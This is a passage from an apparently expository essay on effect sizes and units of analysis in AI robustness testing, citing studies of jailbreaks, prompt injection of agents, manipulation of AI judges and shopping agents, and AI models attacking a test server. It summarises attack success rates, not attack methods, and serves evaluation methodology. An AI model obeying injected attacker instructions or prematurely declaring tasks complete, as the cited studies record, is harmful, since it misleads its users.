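| 2 | 0.84 | 7.9 | 38 |
| 3 | 0.97 | 1.7 | 77 |
| 4 | 0.995 | 0.2 | 96 |
| 5 | 0.9996 | 0.02 | over 99 |

Raising d from 2 to 3 adds 0.12 to delta, but raising it from 3 to 4 adds only 0.03. An experiment with five runs per group can't show that last increase. It compares 25 pairs of runs, so the highest possible delta below 1 is 0.96, which requires 24 wins and a tie. A true delta of 0.97 or 0.995 will usually be measured as exactly 1.

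With the example data, the formula converts the d values of 3.60 for A and 2.87 for B into deltas of 0.99 and 0.96. Both deltas are below 1 because bell curves always overlap a little, and A's is higher because its d is higher. The reverse conversion is worse because it turns an observed delta of 1 into an infinite d.

It is therefore sensible to calculate delta from the runs themselves as well as from d. *Automated Perceptually-Motivated Assessment of Photographic Consistency in Paired Clinical Photographs* (2026), which tests software for comparing medical photographs, similarly converts d′, a close relative of d, into an area under the ROC curve and also reports the area calculated directly from the scores. One of its four sets of photographs has no variation, and according to the paper, any d′ calculated against that set merely "rescales a mean difference".

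### Ties at the ends of the scale

Complete separation occurs when two systems are at opposite ends of the scale. When both are at the same end, the problem is ties. If attacks succeed in all 100 attempts in every run on both systems, all 25 pairs of runs tie and delta is 0. Cohen's d is undefined in this case, which at least alerts the reader, but a delta of 0 looks like an ordinary finding of no difference.

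The systems may still differ. Suppose the true attack success rates are 0.1 percent on one system and 0.01 percent on the other, a tenfold difference. If attempts are independent, five runs of 100 attempts on each system will all score 0 with probability 0.999⁵⁰⁰ × 0.9999⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.58, so more than half of such experiments would give a delta of exactly 0.

One attempt is enough to break the ties. In the next table, every attack on the first system succeeds, and a few attacks on the second fail.

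| Runs on the second system | Failed attacks (of 500) | Delta | Customary label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 100, 100, 100, 100 | 0 | 0 | Negligible |
| 100, 100, 100, 100, 99 | 1 | 0.2 | Small |
| 100, 100, 100, 99, 99 | 2 | 0.4 | Medium |
| 100, 100, 99, 99, 99 | 3 | 0.6 | Large |
| 100, 100, 100, 100, 97 | 3 | 0.2 | Small |
| 100, 100, 100, 100, 40 | 60 | 0.2 | Small |

Each run that falls below 100 adds 0.2 to delta, however far it falls. Three failed attacks produce a large effect if they happen in three different runs and a small one if they happen in the same run. Sixty failures in one run also produce a small effect. With ten runs per system, each imperfect run would add 0.1 instead, but the size of its drop still wouldn't matter.

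Reporting the number of ties next to delta would make these cases easier to recognise. A delta of 0 from 25 ties means no pair of results differed, whereas a delta of 0 from 12 wins, 12 losses and one tie means the two systems' results overlapped heavily.

### Uncertainty when delta is 1

A delta of 1 from five runs per group is only an estimate, and the two groups might overlap if there were more runs. But the usual methods for expressing this uncertainty fail when the estimated delta is 1.

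The most common method is the bootstrap. The researcher draws five runs at random from each group, putting each run back after drawing it so that some can appear more than once and others not at all, and recalculates delta. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95 percent of the deltas form the interval. With Defence A, every draw from the undefended group is at least 96 and every draw from the defended group is at most 93, so every resampled delta is 1 and the interval is [1, 1]. The interval would be the same with only two runs per group, so its zero width doesn't show that the estimate is precise.

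For a related reason, Nadaf reports an interval of [1.0, 1.0] for the proportional reduction in a model's misbehaviour after an intervention. The interval has no width because the rate after the intervention was exactly zero. Elsewhere, Nadaf declines to report a slope because it was positive in every usable bootstrap sample. Nadaf argues that a bootstrap interval is informative only if the resampling could have produced a result of no effect. Resampling can't produce that result when the groups are completely separated.

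The bias-corrected and accelerated bootstrap also fails under complete separation. *The Dice Roll Method* reports delta with intervals of this kind, which shift their ends to allow for bias and skewness. The bias correction depends on the share of resampled values that fall below the original estimate. In that case the share is zero, so the correction is infinite, and the formula for skewness becomes 0/0. Software may return a missing value, which is less misleading than [1, 1].

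Formulas based on the estimated variance have the same weakness. Schüürhuis, Konietschke and Brunner (2025), in *A New Approach to the Nonparametric Behrens–Fisher Problem With Compatible Confidence Intervals*, use an estimate of the variance of A that can't exceed

A(1 − A) / (m − 1)

where m is the number of observations in the smaller group. When A is 1, this limit is 0, so the estimated variance must be 0 as well. An interval that adds and subtracts a multiple of the standard error then has no width.

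When separation is almost complete, the usual interval can instead extend past the largest possible value. In an artificial example from Schüürhuis and colleagues with ten values against seven, A is 0.8 and its interval runs from 0.55 to 1.05. This corresponds to a delta of 0.6 with an interval from 0.10 to 1.10, although delta can't exceed 1. They propose an interval that always stays within the possible range. In their simulations, it contained the true value more reliably than the usual interval when effects were large.

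The exact p-value is still valid under complete separation. If a defence made no difference, each of the 252 ways of dividing ten results into two groups of five would be equally likely. Only two of these divisions separate the groups completely, one in each direction, so the two-sided p-value is 2/252, or 0.008. This is the smallest value the Mann-Whitney test can give with five runs per group. It is the same for all four defences, so it doesn't help rank them either.

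With three runs per group, there are only 20 ways to divide the six runs, so the smallest p-value is 2/20, or 0.10. *Fundamentals of Nonparametric Statistical Tests for Dental Clinical Research* warns that the test can never give a p-value below 0.05 with seven or fewer observations in total. This limit affects studies of AI models, which often use three repetitions. For example, the comparison from Lee and colleagues with a d of 282 has a delta of 1 but an exact p-value of 0.10, again assuming three runs of the clean model.

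The same logic can give delta a useful lower limit, which is the smallest true delta that would produce complete separation reasonably often. The tail-area methods that Newcombe discusses use this idea instead of resampling the data. This approach requires an assumption about how the runs vary. The last column below assumes normal distributions with equal spread and gives the true delta at which complete separation would occur in 2.5 percent of experiments, the usual threshold for the lower end of a 95 percent interval.

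| Runs per group | Smallest two-sided p-value | Lower limit for delta after complete separation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.10 | below 0 |
| 4 | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 0.008 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 0.00001 | 0.73 |

With five runs per group, an observed delta of 1 is therefore compatible with a true delta of about 0.3, which counts as small under the customary thresholds. With ten runs per group, Krishnamachari's practical minimum, it rules out a much wider range of true deltas. These limits are rough because saturated success rates aren't normally distributed, but they are far more realistic than the interval [1, 1].

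The bootstrap interval in the row for three runs is also badly misleading. It is [1, 1], but with a p-value of 0.10, a 95 percent interval that agrees with the Mann-Whitney test has to include a delta of 0. Fay and Malinovsky (2018) developed such intervals for A in *Confidence intervals of the Mann-Whitney parameter*.

Nowak, Pauly and Brunner (2022), in *The nonparametric Behrens-Fisher problem in small samples*, encountered complete separation while comparing tests in simulations. Their theory excludes it, and it made some of their variance estimates zero or negative. To keep the calculation running, they replaced an A of 1 with 1 − 1/(n₁n₂). For five runs against five, that is 0.96, or a delta of 0.92, as if one of the 25 pairs had been reversed. They needed this replacement too rarely for it to affect their results. As an estimate for a robustness study it would be arbitrary, because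 it depends only on the number of runs and would be 0.92 for all four defences.

### Delta in a 400-run study

Larger samples solve most of these problems, but delta can still change greatly depending on which runs are included. Erdem (2026), in *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, had each of four language models attack a deliberately insecure test server in 100 runs. Erdem used delta to compare the number of iterations per run, where an iteration is one command and the server's response. The orchestrating program stopped any run that reached 25 iterations. Because some runs ended early for reasons unrelated to the model, Erdem recalculated four of the six comparisons using only fully successful runs, in which the model got into all three of the server's services.

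| Comparison | Delta, all runs | Delta, fully successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | −0.28 | 0.07 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | −0.38 | −0.07 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o-mini | −0.90 | −0.985 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder and GPT-4o-mini | −0.87 | −0.93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-4o-mini | −0.68 | not reported |
| Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen2.5-Coder | 0.08 | not reported |

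A negative delta means the first model in a pair tended to use fewer iterations. Among successful runs, the differences between Gemini and the first two models nearly disappear, while those involving GPT-4o-mini grow.

For Claude, the main reason is that Anthropic's servers were overloaded during the experiment, which cut short 39 of its 100 runs. In 32 of those 39, errors made up at least 30 percent of the recorded steps, and the runs lasted only 3.2 iterations on average. These 32 runs were shorter than almost every Gemini run they were compared with, which made Claude look quicker than Gemini. Claude's 61 successful runs averaged 16.1 iterations, close to the 16.15 average across all of Gemini's runs.

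Erdem blames the server errors for the change between Qwen and Gemini as well, but they can't be the cause, because neither group contains Claude runs. Qwen's behaviour is a more likely explanation. Of its 75 unsuccessful runs, 52 ended when the model declared the task complete too soon and 20 when it gave up within three iterations. Removing all 75 left only 25 Qwen runs to compare with 85 from Gemini.

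In the comparison between Claude and GPT-4o-mini, delta grew in magnitude while the gap in means shrank. Over all runs, Claude averaged 11.35 iterations and GPT-4o-mini averaged 24.01, a gap of 12.7. Among successful runs, Claude's average rose to 16.1, and GPT-4o-mini's could not have exceeded 26, the highest number in the logs. The gap was therefore at most 9.9 iterations, but delta moved from −0.90 to −0.985 because the two groups overlapped less.

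The iteration limit also affects the two measures differently. Of GPT-4o-mini's 100 runs, 72 reached it, so their full lengths are unknown. A higher limit would probably have raised the model's average and so changed the gap in means. It would not have changed the result of any pair in which the other model's run finished before the limit, because a GPT-4o-mini run that reached the limit already counts as longer, whatever its full length. Delta is therefore the safer statistic for data cut off in this way.

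Both columns of the table have a problem. One includes Claude's interrupted runs, which provide little evidence about the model, so there is a good case for removing them. The other leaves out Qwen's early exits, which are part of how Qwen behaves, so it measures how long Qwen's successful attacks last rather than how long all its attacks last. Excluding only the runs that server errors had cut short would have avoided both problems.

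## How the choice of observation changes both numbers

Every d and delta given so far for the four defences treats a run as one observation. The same data also contain 500 attempts per condition, each scored 1 or 0, and calculating from those gives very different values:

| Defence | Rate difference (points) | d over runs | d over attempts | Delta over runs | Delta over attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
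| A | 9 | 3.60 | 0.37 | 1 | 0.09 |
| B | 58 | 2.87 | 1.61 | 1 | 0.58 |
| C | 97 | 73.3 | 8.0 | 1 | 0.97 |
| D | 98 | 87.7 | 9.9 | 1 | 0.98 |

B now ranks above A on both measures, and delta distinguishes all four defences. Only the unit of analysis (what counts as one observation) changed.

### Delta over attempts is the rate difference

The last column is the rate difference divided by 100. This always happens with yes-or-no data. Suppose an attempt succeeds with probability p₁ on the first system and p₂ on the second. The first system has the higher score in a pair only if its attempt succeeds and the other fails, which has probability p₁(1 − p₂). The reverse has probability p₂(1 − p₁), and all other pairs tie. So

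delta = p₁(1 − p₂) − p₂(1 − p₁) = p₁ − p₁p₂ − p₂ + p₁p₂ = p₁ − p₂

For Defence A, pairing each attempt on the undefended system with each attempt on the defended one gives 500 × 500 = 250,000 pairs. Only the attempt on the undefended system succeeds in 490 × 55 = 26,950 pairs, and only the attempt on the defended system succeeds in 10 × 445 = 4,450. The difference is 22,500, and dividing it by 250,000 gives a Cliff's delta of 0.09.

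Delta over attempts therefore reaches 1 only if attacks always succeed on one system and always fail on the other. It also adds no information beyond the rate difference. The usual labels for delta make little sense here, since their thresholds become rate differences of 14.7, 33 and 47.4 points. The effect of a defence that cut the success rate from 14 percent to zero would be labelled "negligible".

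Cohen's d is less extreme when each observation is an attempt rather than a run, but it still grows without bound as the two rates approach 0 and 100 percent. It is about 14 for rates of 100 and 1 percent, about 45 for 100 and 0.1 percent, and undefined for 100 and 0 percent.

If the observation is an attack goal instead, delta still equals the rate difference, but both values depend on how many attempts each goal gets. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, changing the number and arrangement of attempts reversed the ranking of two attacks.

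### Prompts as observations

Suppose each run in the example tries the same 100 attack prompts once. Each prompt then has five attempts per condition, so a third option is to use the 100 per-prompt success rates as the observations.

The run totals don't show how the failures fall across prompts, and the effect sizes depend on it. There were 55 failed attacks with Defence A and 10 with no defence. Here are two arrangements that fit the totals:

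- Concentrated: with A, 7 prompts fail in all five runs, 8 fail in some runs and 85 never fail. With no defence, 4 prompts fail in some runs.
- Spread out: every failure within a condition falls on a different prompt, so 55 prompts fail once with A and 10 fail once with no defence.

| Observation | Number per condition | Rate difference (points) | d | Delta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt | 500 | 9 | 0.37 | 0.09 |
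| Prompt, failures concentrated | 100 | 9 | 0.41 | 0.11 |
| Prompt, failures spread out | 100 | 9 | 1.09 | 0.45 |
| Run | 5 | 9 | 3.60 | 1 |

Cliff's delta for this one defence is negligible, medium or large by the customary labels, depending on the row, even though the difference in attack success rate is 9 points in every row.

Averaging over several attempts, whether by prompt or by run, makes each observation less noisy. The groups then overlap less, so both effect sizes increase. Delta can still reach its limit when prompts are the unit. Nadaf, for example, reports a delta of 1.00 for a 59.4-point rise in a model's average alignment score on a 100-point scale.

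### More attempts per run, larger d

If attempts are independent, the success rate over m attempts has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/m). The spread between runs therefore shrinks with the square root of the number of attempts per run, and d grows in proportion:

d over runs = (p₁ − p₂) / √[ (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / 2m ] = √m × d over attempts

The table applies this to true success rates of 98 and 89 percent, the measured rates for no defence and Defence A.

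| Attempts per run | Pooled SD (points) | d | Delta | d if true rates also vary between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 0.37 | 0.09 | 0.37 |
| 10 | 7.7 | 1.2 | 0.55 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 2.4 | 3.7 | 0.99 | 2.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.24 | 37 | 1.00 | 4.5 |

A laboratory that made 10,000 attempts per run would report a d ten times as large as one that made 100, for the same defence against the same attacks. A run-level d is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper also gives the number of attempts per run, and comparing values from studies with different numbers of attempts per run is close to meaningless.

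If the runs' true success rates differ, d levels off as attempts per run increase, because more attempts make each run's measured rate more precise but don't reduce the true spread between runs. The limit is the gap between the groups divided by that spread. The last column assumes a true spread of 2 points in both groups, which caps d at 4.5. The effect is stronger for defence B. Multiplying its attempt-level d by √100 gives a predicted run-level d of 16, but the actual value is 2.87 because B's runs vary far more than they would by chance.

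The same pattern appears in psychology, with people in place of runs. In the simulations of *Revisiting the importance of model fitting for model-based fMRI*, the effect size between two groups of learners rose with the number of trials per person, steeply below about 100 trials and more slowly after that. *Published estimates of group differences in multisensory integration are inflated* is about an illusion to which some people are much more prone than others. In its simulations, raising the number of trials per person from 10 to 1,000 did not change the chance of detecting a group difference, because people differed from each other more than each person's responses varied between trials.

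### Attempts that aren't independent

Counting attempts ranks the defences correctly but can badly understate the uncertainty. If B's 500 attempts were independent, the 95 percent interval for its delta of 0.58 would be 0.54 to 0.62. The interval calculated from its five runs is 0.23 to 0.93, which is more believable because B's runs vary so much that a sixth could have almost any success rate. A's runs vary about as much as chance predicts, so its two intervals are similar, at 0.06 to 0.12 from attempts and 0.05 to 0.13 from runs.

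Attempts depend on each other when they share something that affects the result, such as a prompt, a seed or a trained model. Statisticians call a group of such attempts a cluster. If clusters contain m attempts each, and any two attempts in a cluster have correlation ρ, the variance of the overall success rate is

1 + (m − 1)ρ

times what it would be with independent attempts. Even a weak correlation matters in large clusters. With 100 attempts per cluster and a correlation of 0.05, the variance is about six times as large, so an interval that ignores the clusters is less than half as wide as it should be. If the correlation is 1, each cluster is worth a single attempt.

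Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, measured this error on three standard tests of language models. Allowing for shared passages made the standard error 3.05 times as large on DROP, which asks several questions about each passage. The ratio was 1.88 for a set of maths problems translated into several languages, but only 1.10 for another reading test.

Judges and prompt wordings create clusters too. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found that ordinary standard errors in two applications, on safety and political ideology, were 53 to 70 percent smaller than ones that accounted for the choice of judge and wording. In another data set, the ordinary 95 percent intervals contained the true value less often as the sample grew, because more data narrowed the intervals without reducing the error from using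 one particular judge and wording.

The usual remedy is to bootstrap whole clusters, drawing prompts or runs at random and keeping all the attempts from each one. The library *evalci* (2026) does this for repeated answers to the same question. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions because it asks each one in several paraphrases, which are not independent. Resampling runs also works better with delta over attempts than with delta over runs. For Defence A, delta over attempts can range from 0.03 to 0.15 across resamples, whereas delta over runs is always 1. Five runs are still too few for a trustworthy interval.

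Changing the unit of observation can change both the estimate and its uncertainty. Nadaf tested a restriction on training that was meant to make a model less prone to misaligned answers. The restriction lowered the measure of misalignment by 0.541 (p = 0.033) when computed over individual test items, and by 0.647 (p = 0.052) when computed over prompts. Under a strict 0.05 cutoff, only the first result is significant. Averaging by prompt gives each prompt equal weight, while counting every item gives more weight to prompts with more items. This can matter a great deal when a few prompts supply most of the answers, as in Nadaf's main comparisons, where 8 of the 83 prompts supplied 400 of every 700 answers.

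### Resampling at two levels

Some studies need more than one kind of cluster. *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs* (Gros and Gleave, 2026) tested several prompt layouts that might protect AI judges from manipulation. For each judge and layout, three attacker models each ran six separate searches for a successful attack. The researchers then tried the best attack from each of the 18 searches on the same 60 new items. A repeat of the study would find different attacks and might also use different items.

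The bootstrap therefore resamples both searches and items. In each of 10,000 rounds, it randomly draws searches within each attacker model and then items, using the same items for both layouts, and recalculates the attack success rate from this sample. For GPT-5.4 marking maths answers, the average rate was 28 percent with the plainest layout and 60 percent with the untrusted text in a mock tool result. The difference was 31.6 percentage points, with an interval from 13.1 to 49.9.

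That interval is wide because some searches found an attack that worked on nearly everything and others found nothing useful. With the plainest layout, the standard deviation across searches was 36 points. Treating all 18 × 60 = 1,080 attempts as independent would give that layout's success rate a standard error of 1.4 points, but calculating it from the variation between searches gives 8.5 points. The same variation keeps d from growing much when each observation is a search instead of an attempt. It rises from about 0.7 to 0.85, whereas under the square-root rule for 60 attempts per search it would exceed 5.

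Runs can also hide uncertainty. If every run uses the same prompts, the spread between runs says nothing about how the results would change with other prompts. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the total variance into two parts:

total variance = variance between questions + variance between answers to the same question

If a model answers 50 of 100 true-or-false questions correctly and never changes its answers, its score is the same in every run. Another 100 questions from the same source would typically change the score by about 5 points.

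Most real tests have both kinds of variance. Miller works through a case in which the questions' success probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1. A third of the variance comes from differences between questions, which repeated attempts can't reduce. By Miller's formula, five attempts at each of 100 questions, or 500 attempts in total, are about as informative as one attempt at each of 214 different questions.

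### The same prompts on both systems

Most robustness tests use the same prompts on both systems, and a prompt that fails on one is more likely to fail on the other. Comparing the two systems' results prompt by prompt removes this shared variation. If the results have equal variances and a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the difference. (Miller's worked example gives a reduction of a third, but the formula before it gives a half.) In Wang's example, models solve about half of 164 programming problems. An unpaired comparison needs a gap of about 11 percentage points to reach significance, and a paired one needs about 8. Pairing and also averaging over many answers to each problem reduces the gap needed to 2 to 4 points.

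McNemar's test is the standard test when each prompt is tried once on each system. Let b be the number of prompts that succeed only on the first system and c the number that succeed only on the second. The difference in success rates is (b − c)/n, where n is the total number of prompts. The test ignores prompts with the same result on both systems. If the systems were equally easy to attack, each of the remaining b + c prompts would be equally likely to succeed on either one, so the p-value is calculated as for b + c tosses of a fair coin.

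In the third run of the example, attacks fail on 2 of the 100 prompts with no defence and on 11 with Defence A. If both of the 2 are among the 11, b is 9, c is 0 and the p-value is 0.004. If neither is, b is 11, c is 2 and the p-value is 0.02. An unpaired test gives 0.01 in both cases because it does not account for which prompts the attacks failed on.

The paired version of delta compares each prompt only with itself, so it is also (b − c)/n, or 0.09 in both cases. With one yes-or-no attempt per prompt, pairing changes the uncertainty but not delta. Pairing can change delta when each prompt has several attempts. For example, if A's 55 failures and the undefended system's 10 all fall on different prompts, paired delta is (55 − 10)/100, or 0.45.

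*ASPI* (Sehwag, Shan and colleagues, 2026) uses McNemar's test on 728 scenarios in which an AI agent might follow an attacker's instructions. Each scenario has one version with a complete task and one in which the agent must first ask the user for a missing detail. For OpenAI's o3, the attack success rate rose from 1.8 to 34.0 percent. The paired comparisons exclude scenarios in which the agent went ahead without asking, so both rates come from the same scenarios. By contrast, *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), an audit of jailbreak defences, uses tests that treat prompts as independent and unpaired. When two conditions share prompts, such tests usually overstate the uncertainty, which is safer than understating it.

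Pairing and clustering can also have opposite effects on the width of an interval. *Consensus Within, Competition Between* (Ullah, Acharya and Khojasteh, 2026) compared teams of language-model agents guarding an area in a simulated game. Intruders got through in 32 percent of 240 episodes against one team and 15 percent of 240 against another. Both teams played from the same 30 random starting positions, so the researchers calculated one difference per starting position and used those 30 values to get an interval of 9 to 24 points. Treating all 480 episodes as independent would give almost the same interval, 10 to 24 points, perhaps because pairing added about as much precision as the repeated use of each starting position removed.

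A single statistical model can compare more than two systems at once. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) describes one that gives each cluster of questions its own upward or downward shift. The model uses one typical shift size for all clusters, so Miller's formula, which works directly from the data, is safer when some clusters are much more uniform than others.

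### Real differences and sampling noise

The spread between observations usually mixes real differences with chance. Seip and Hein (2026), in *Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration*, separate the two for an attack that tries to make an AI shopping agent choose a particular product. They tested 40 target products. Each appeared equally often in all five positions on the page, with random competitors, for a total of 25 or 50 attempts per target. The observation is a target, and its value is the share of attempts in which the agent chose it. The variance across targets is approximately

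observed variance = variance between targets + [ p(1 − p) − V ] / n

The last term is the sampling noise, where p(1 − p) is averaged over the targets, n is the number of attempts per target, and V measures how much the chance of selection depends on position.

If the agent always picks the first product on the page, every target scores exactly 20 percent, because each is first in exactly a fifth of its attempts. V then equals p(1 − p), and both the noise term and the observed spread are zero. Something close to this happened with Kimi-VL, one of the models tested, when it was prompted only for an action and not for reasoning. All figures in the table are in percentage points.

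| Kimi-VL | Mean selection rate | Observed SD | SD between targets | SD from sampling noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack, with reasoning | 20.2 | 10.6 | 9.0 | 5.5 |
| No attack, action only | 20.1 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| Attack, with reasoning | 97.7 | 6.0 | 5.5 | 2.5 |
| Attack, action only | 98.9 | 6.6 | 6.6 | 0.9 |

For Qwen3-VL, another model that mostly chose by position, the observed standard deviation was 1.3 points. If the researchers had assigned positions at random, chance alone would have produced a standard deviation of about 5.7 points.

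The attack raises Kimi-VL's selection rate by about 78 points with or without reasoning, but d is 9.0 with reasoning and 16.8 without it. Nearly all of that difference comes from the model's tendency to pick the first product when there is no attack, which has little to do with the attack's strength.

The decomposition also suggests that dividing by the standard deviation between targets, without the sampling noise, would stop d from growing with the number of attempts. This would help in cases like EvoCUA, another of the models, where noise made up about 70 percent of the observed variance in one setting with no attack. But it makes the denominator even smaller, and if the targets don't really differ in either condition, the denominator is zero however many attempts the researchers make.

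### Matching the unit to the question

The right unit depends on what a reader wants to predict.

| Question | Observation | What the experiment has to vary |
|---|---|---|
| Will another try at one of these prompts succeed? | Attempt | The model's random choice of words |
| Will the defence hold against new prompts of the same kind? | Prompt | The prompts |
| Will the defence work on a retrained model? | Trained model | The training seed |
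| Will a new search find an equally good attack? | Search | The search seed |

Attempts are the right observations when the prompts and the model are fixed, for example when a company wants to know how often a known set of attacks succeeds against a finished product. The analysis should still group attempts by prompt. For most claims about robustness, prompts are better observations, because real attackers won't restrict themselves to the test set.

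Supporting a claim about a training method requires several trained models, and running more attempts on each model does not replace training more models. For instance, Lelle's three retrained models were each tested on 60 attack prompts, which gives 180 attempts but only three observations of the effect of retraining.

An analysis cannot recover variation that the experiment left out. Nadaf compared an intervention with a randomly chosen alternative but drew that alternative only once, and notes that the intervals therefore account for variation across prompts but not across random draws. Gros and Gleave kept the same three attacker models when resampling, so their intervals account for variation across new searches by those models but not for the effect of adding another attacker.

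## Measures made for proportions

An attack success rate is a proportion, and statisticians have several measures for comparing two proportions. The next table lists four that use only the overall success rates. In the running example, attacks succeeded in 490 of 500 attempts with no defence, and in 445, 200, 5 and 0 of 500 with defences A, B, C and D.

| Measure | A | B | C | D | Possible range |
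|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate difference (points) | 9 | 58 | 97 | 98 | −100 to 100 |
| Cohen's h | 0.39 | 1.49 | 2.66 | 2.86 | −π to π |
| Log odds ratio | 1.80 | 4.30 | 8.49 | infinite | unlimited |
| Ratio of success rates, defended to undefended | 0.91 | 0.41 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 upwards |

Every row puts the defences in the same order, with A last. That is bound to happen when all the defences share one baseline, because each measure then depends only on the defended rate. When the baselines differ, the measures can disagree:

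| Change in success rate (percent) | Rate difference (points) | h | Odds ratio | Ratio of rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98 to 49 | 49 | 1.31 | 51 | 0.50 |
| 50 to 25 | 25 | 0.52 | 3.0 | 0.50 |
| 60 to 50 | 10 | 0.20 | 1.5 | 0.83 |
| 10 to 0 | 10 | 0.64 | infinite | 0 |
| 2 to 1 | 1 | 0.08 | 2.0 | 0.50 |

Lowering an attack success rate from 60 to 50 percent prevents ten times as many successful attacks per hundred attempts as lowering it from 2 to 1 percent, but the second change is larger when measured by the odds ratio or the ratio of rates.

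### The rate difference

The rate difference, p₁ − p₂, which equals delta over attempts, exists for every pair of rates, including 0 and 100 percent.

The rate difference can understate how much a defence near 0 percent matters to anyone who faces a persistent attacker. Suppose a defence lowers the success rate from 1 to 0.1 percent, a difference of 0.9 points. The probability that an attacker gets through at least once in 100 independent attempts would fall from 63.4 percent (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) to 9.5 percent, a difference of about 54 points.

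*ARMOR++* (Korgialas, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses the rate difference as its main effect size. It tests attacks that try to make detectors of AI-generated faces classify fake images as real. Against one detector, its attack succeeded on 44.3 percent of 713 images and an earlier attack on 39.6 percent, a difference of 4.7 percentage points (95 percent interval 1.9 to 7.7). The same result could be reported as a 12 percent relative improvement, an odds ratio of 1.22 or a Cohen's h of 0.10.

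They chose the rate difference because relative percentages are "easily inflated over low baselines", and they say they quote relative figures only next to absolute ones. They don't quite do this in their discussion, where they give the loss from removing either of two components of the attack as 12 to 15 percent. That sounds larger than the absolute losses of 5.5 and 6.5 percentage points.

### Cohen's h

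Cohen's h converts each rate to an angle before subtracting:

h = 2 arcsin √p₁ − 2 arcsin √p₂

Here arcsin is the inverse sine, in radians. A rate of 0 becomes 0 and a rate of 100 percent becomes π, so the absolute value of h cannot exceed π, or about 3.14. For Defence A, the two angles are 2.86 and 2.47, so h is 0.39.

The conversion makes up for the shrinking spread near the ends of the scale. Cohen's d over attempts divides the gap between two success rates by the spread at those two rates. Cohen's h in effect splits the gap into tiny steps, divides each step by the spread at that point, √(p(1 − p)), and adds up the results. The two measures nearly agree for A (h is 0.39 and d is 0.37) and for B (1.49 and 1.61), but for D, h is 2.86 and d is 9.9. If attacks always succeed on one system and always fail on the other, h is π and d is undefined.

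As a result, pairs of rates with the same h are about equally easy to tell apart with a given number of attempts. Ackerman, Rabinovich and colleagues (2024) illustrate this with accuracy scores in *A Novel Metric for Measuring the Robustness of Large Language Models*. A fall from 100 to 80 percent has an h of 0.93, while a fall from 80 to 60 percent has an h of 0.44. Accuracy would have to fall from 80 to about 36 percent to match the h of the first fall.

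Differences that are equally easy to detect may not be equally important. A rise in attack success from 0 to 1 percent has an h of 0.20, and so does a rise from 50 to 60 percent. The value also has no natural unit, so readers can't convert an h of 0.39 into a number of attacks without knowing at least one of the rates.

Cohen's thresholds for h are the same as for d. By these thresholds, A's effect is small and the other three are large. Comparing C directly with D gives an h of 0.20, which barely counts as small. That seems more reasonable for five successes in 500 attempts than the d of 1.4 and delta of 0.6 computed over runs, which both count as large.

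Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, used h to compare how well AI agents attack and defend. In 23 matches, two teams of agents each defended a computer while attacking the other team's identical one. Teams broke into the opposing machine in 13 of 46 cases (28.3 percent) and patched a weakness in their own in 25 of 46 (54.3 percent), a medium effect (h = −0.54). The definition of success mattered more than the choice of effect size. When a patch counted only if the machine's services also stayed fully available, the defensive rate fell to 23.9 percent and h became 0.10 in favour of attack.

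The study also labels an h of 0.10 small and an h of 0.32 medium, although by Cohen's bands the first is negligible and the second is small.

### Odds ratios and the empty cell

The odds of an attack succeeding are the number of successes divided by the number of failures. With no defence they are 490/10, or 49. With Defence A they are 445/55, or 8.1. The odds ratio is 49/8.1, or 6.1, and its natural logarithm is 1.80. Researchers often use the logarithm because swapping the two systems changes only its sign.

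The odds ratio treats rates near 0 and 100 percent the same way, so it doesn't matter whether a paper counts successful attacks or blocked ones. Attacks succeeded 1.10 times as often with no defence as with A, and failed 5.5 times as often with A as with no defence. The odds ratio is the product of these two numbers.

People easily mistake an odds ratio for a ratio of rates. Balassone and colleagues report an odds ratio of 0.33 and correctly describe it as about one-third the odds. A reader could take this to mean that attacks succeeded a third as often as patches, but the ratio of the two rates is 0.52.

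The log odds ratio has no upper limit. If any of the four counts is 0, the odds ratio is 0, infinite or undefined, as with Defence D. The usual remedy is to add half an attempt to each of the four counts. For D this gives

(490.5 × 500.5) / (10.5 × 0.5) = 46,761

and a log odds ratio of 10.8. The correction barely affects A, which goes from 1.80 to 1.76, but for D it largely determines the answer:

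| Amount added to each count | Odds ratio for D | Log odds ratio for D |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 243,000 | 12.4 |
| 0.5 | 46,800 | 10.8 |
| 1 | 22,400 | 10.0 |

The corrected value also depends on the number of attempts. If attacks had succeeded 49 times out of 50 with no defence and 0 times out of 50 with D, D's corrected log odds ratio would be 8.1. That is lower than C's 8.3, so a defence that blocked every attack in a smaller test could rank below one that let through five in 500. With 5,000 attempts per condition and the same rates, D's value would be 13.1.

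The correction can even produce an effect when the observed success rates are identical. If all 100 attacks on one system and all 500 on another fail, the corrected odds ratio is 500.5/100.5, or about 5.

The standard error of the log odds ratio is √(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d), where a, b, c and d are the four corrected counts. For D, the interval for the odds ratio runs from about 2,700 to 800,000, and about 95 percent of the estimated variance comes from the half success that the researcher added. The upper limit is also artificial, because the true success rate could be 0, which would make the true odds ratio infinite.

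### Ratios and small baselines

The ratio of success rates is the easiest relative measure to understand. Under Defence B, attacks succeed 0.41 times as often as with no defence, a relative reduction of 59 percent. The ratio is useful when both rates are low and attackers can retry, because cutting the success rate to a tenth means attackers need about ten times as many attempts per success.

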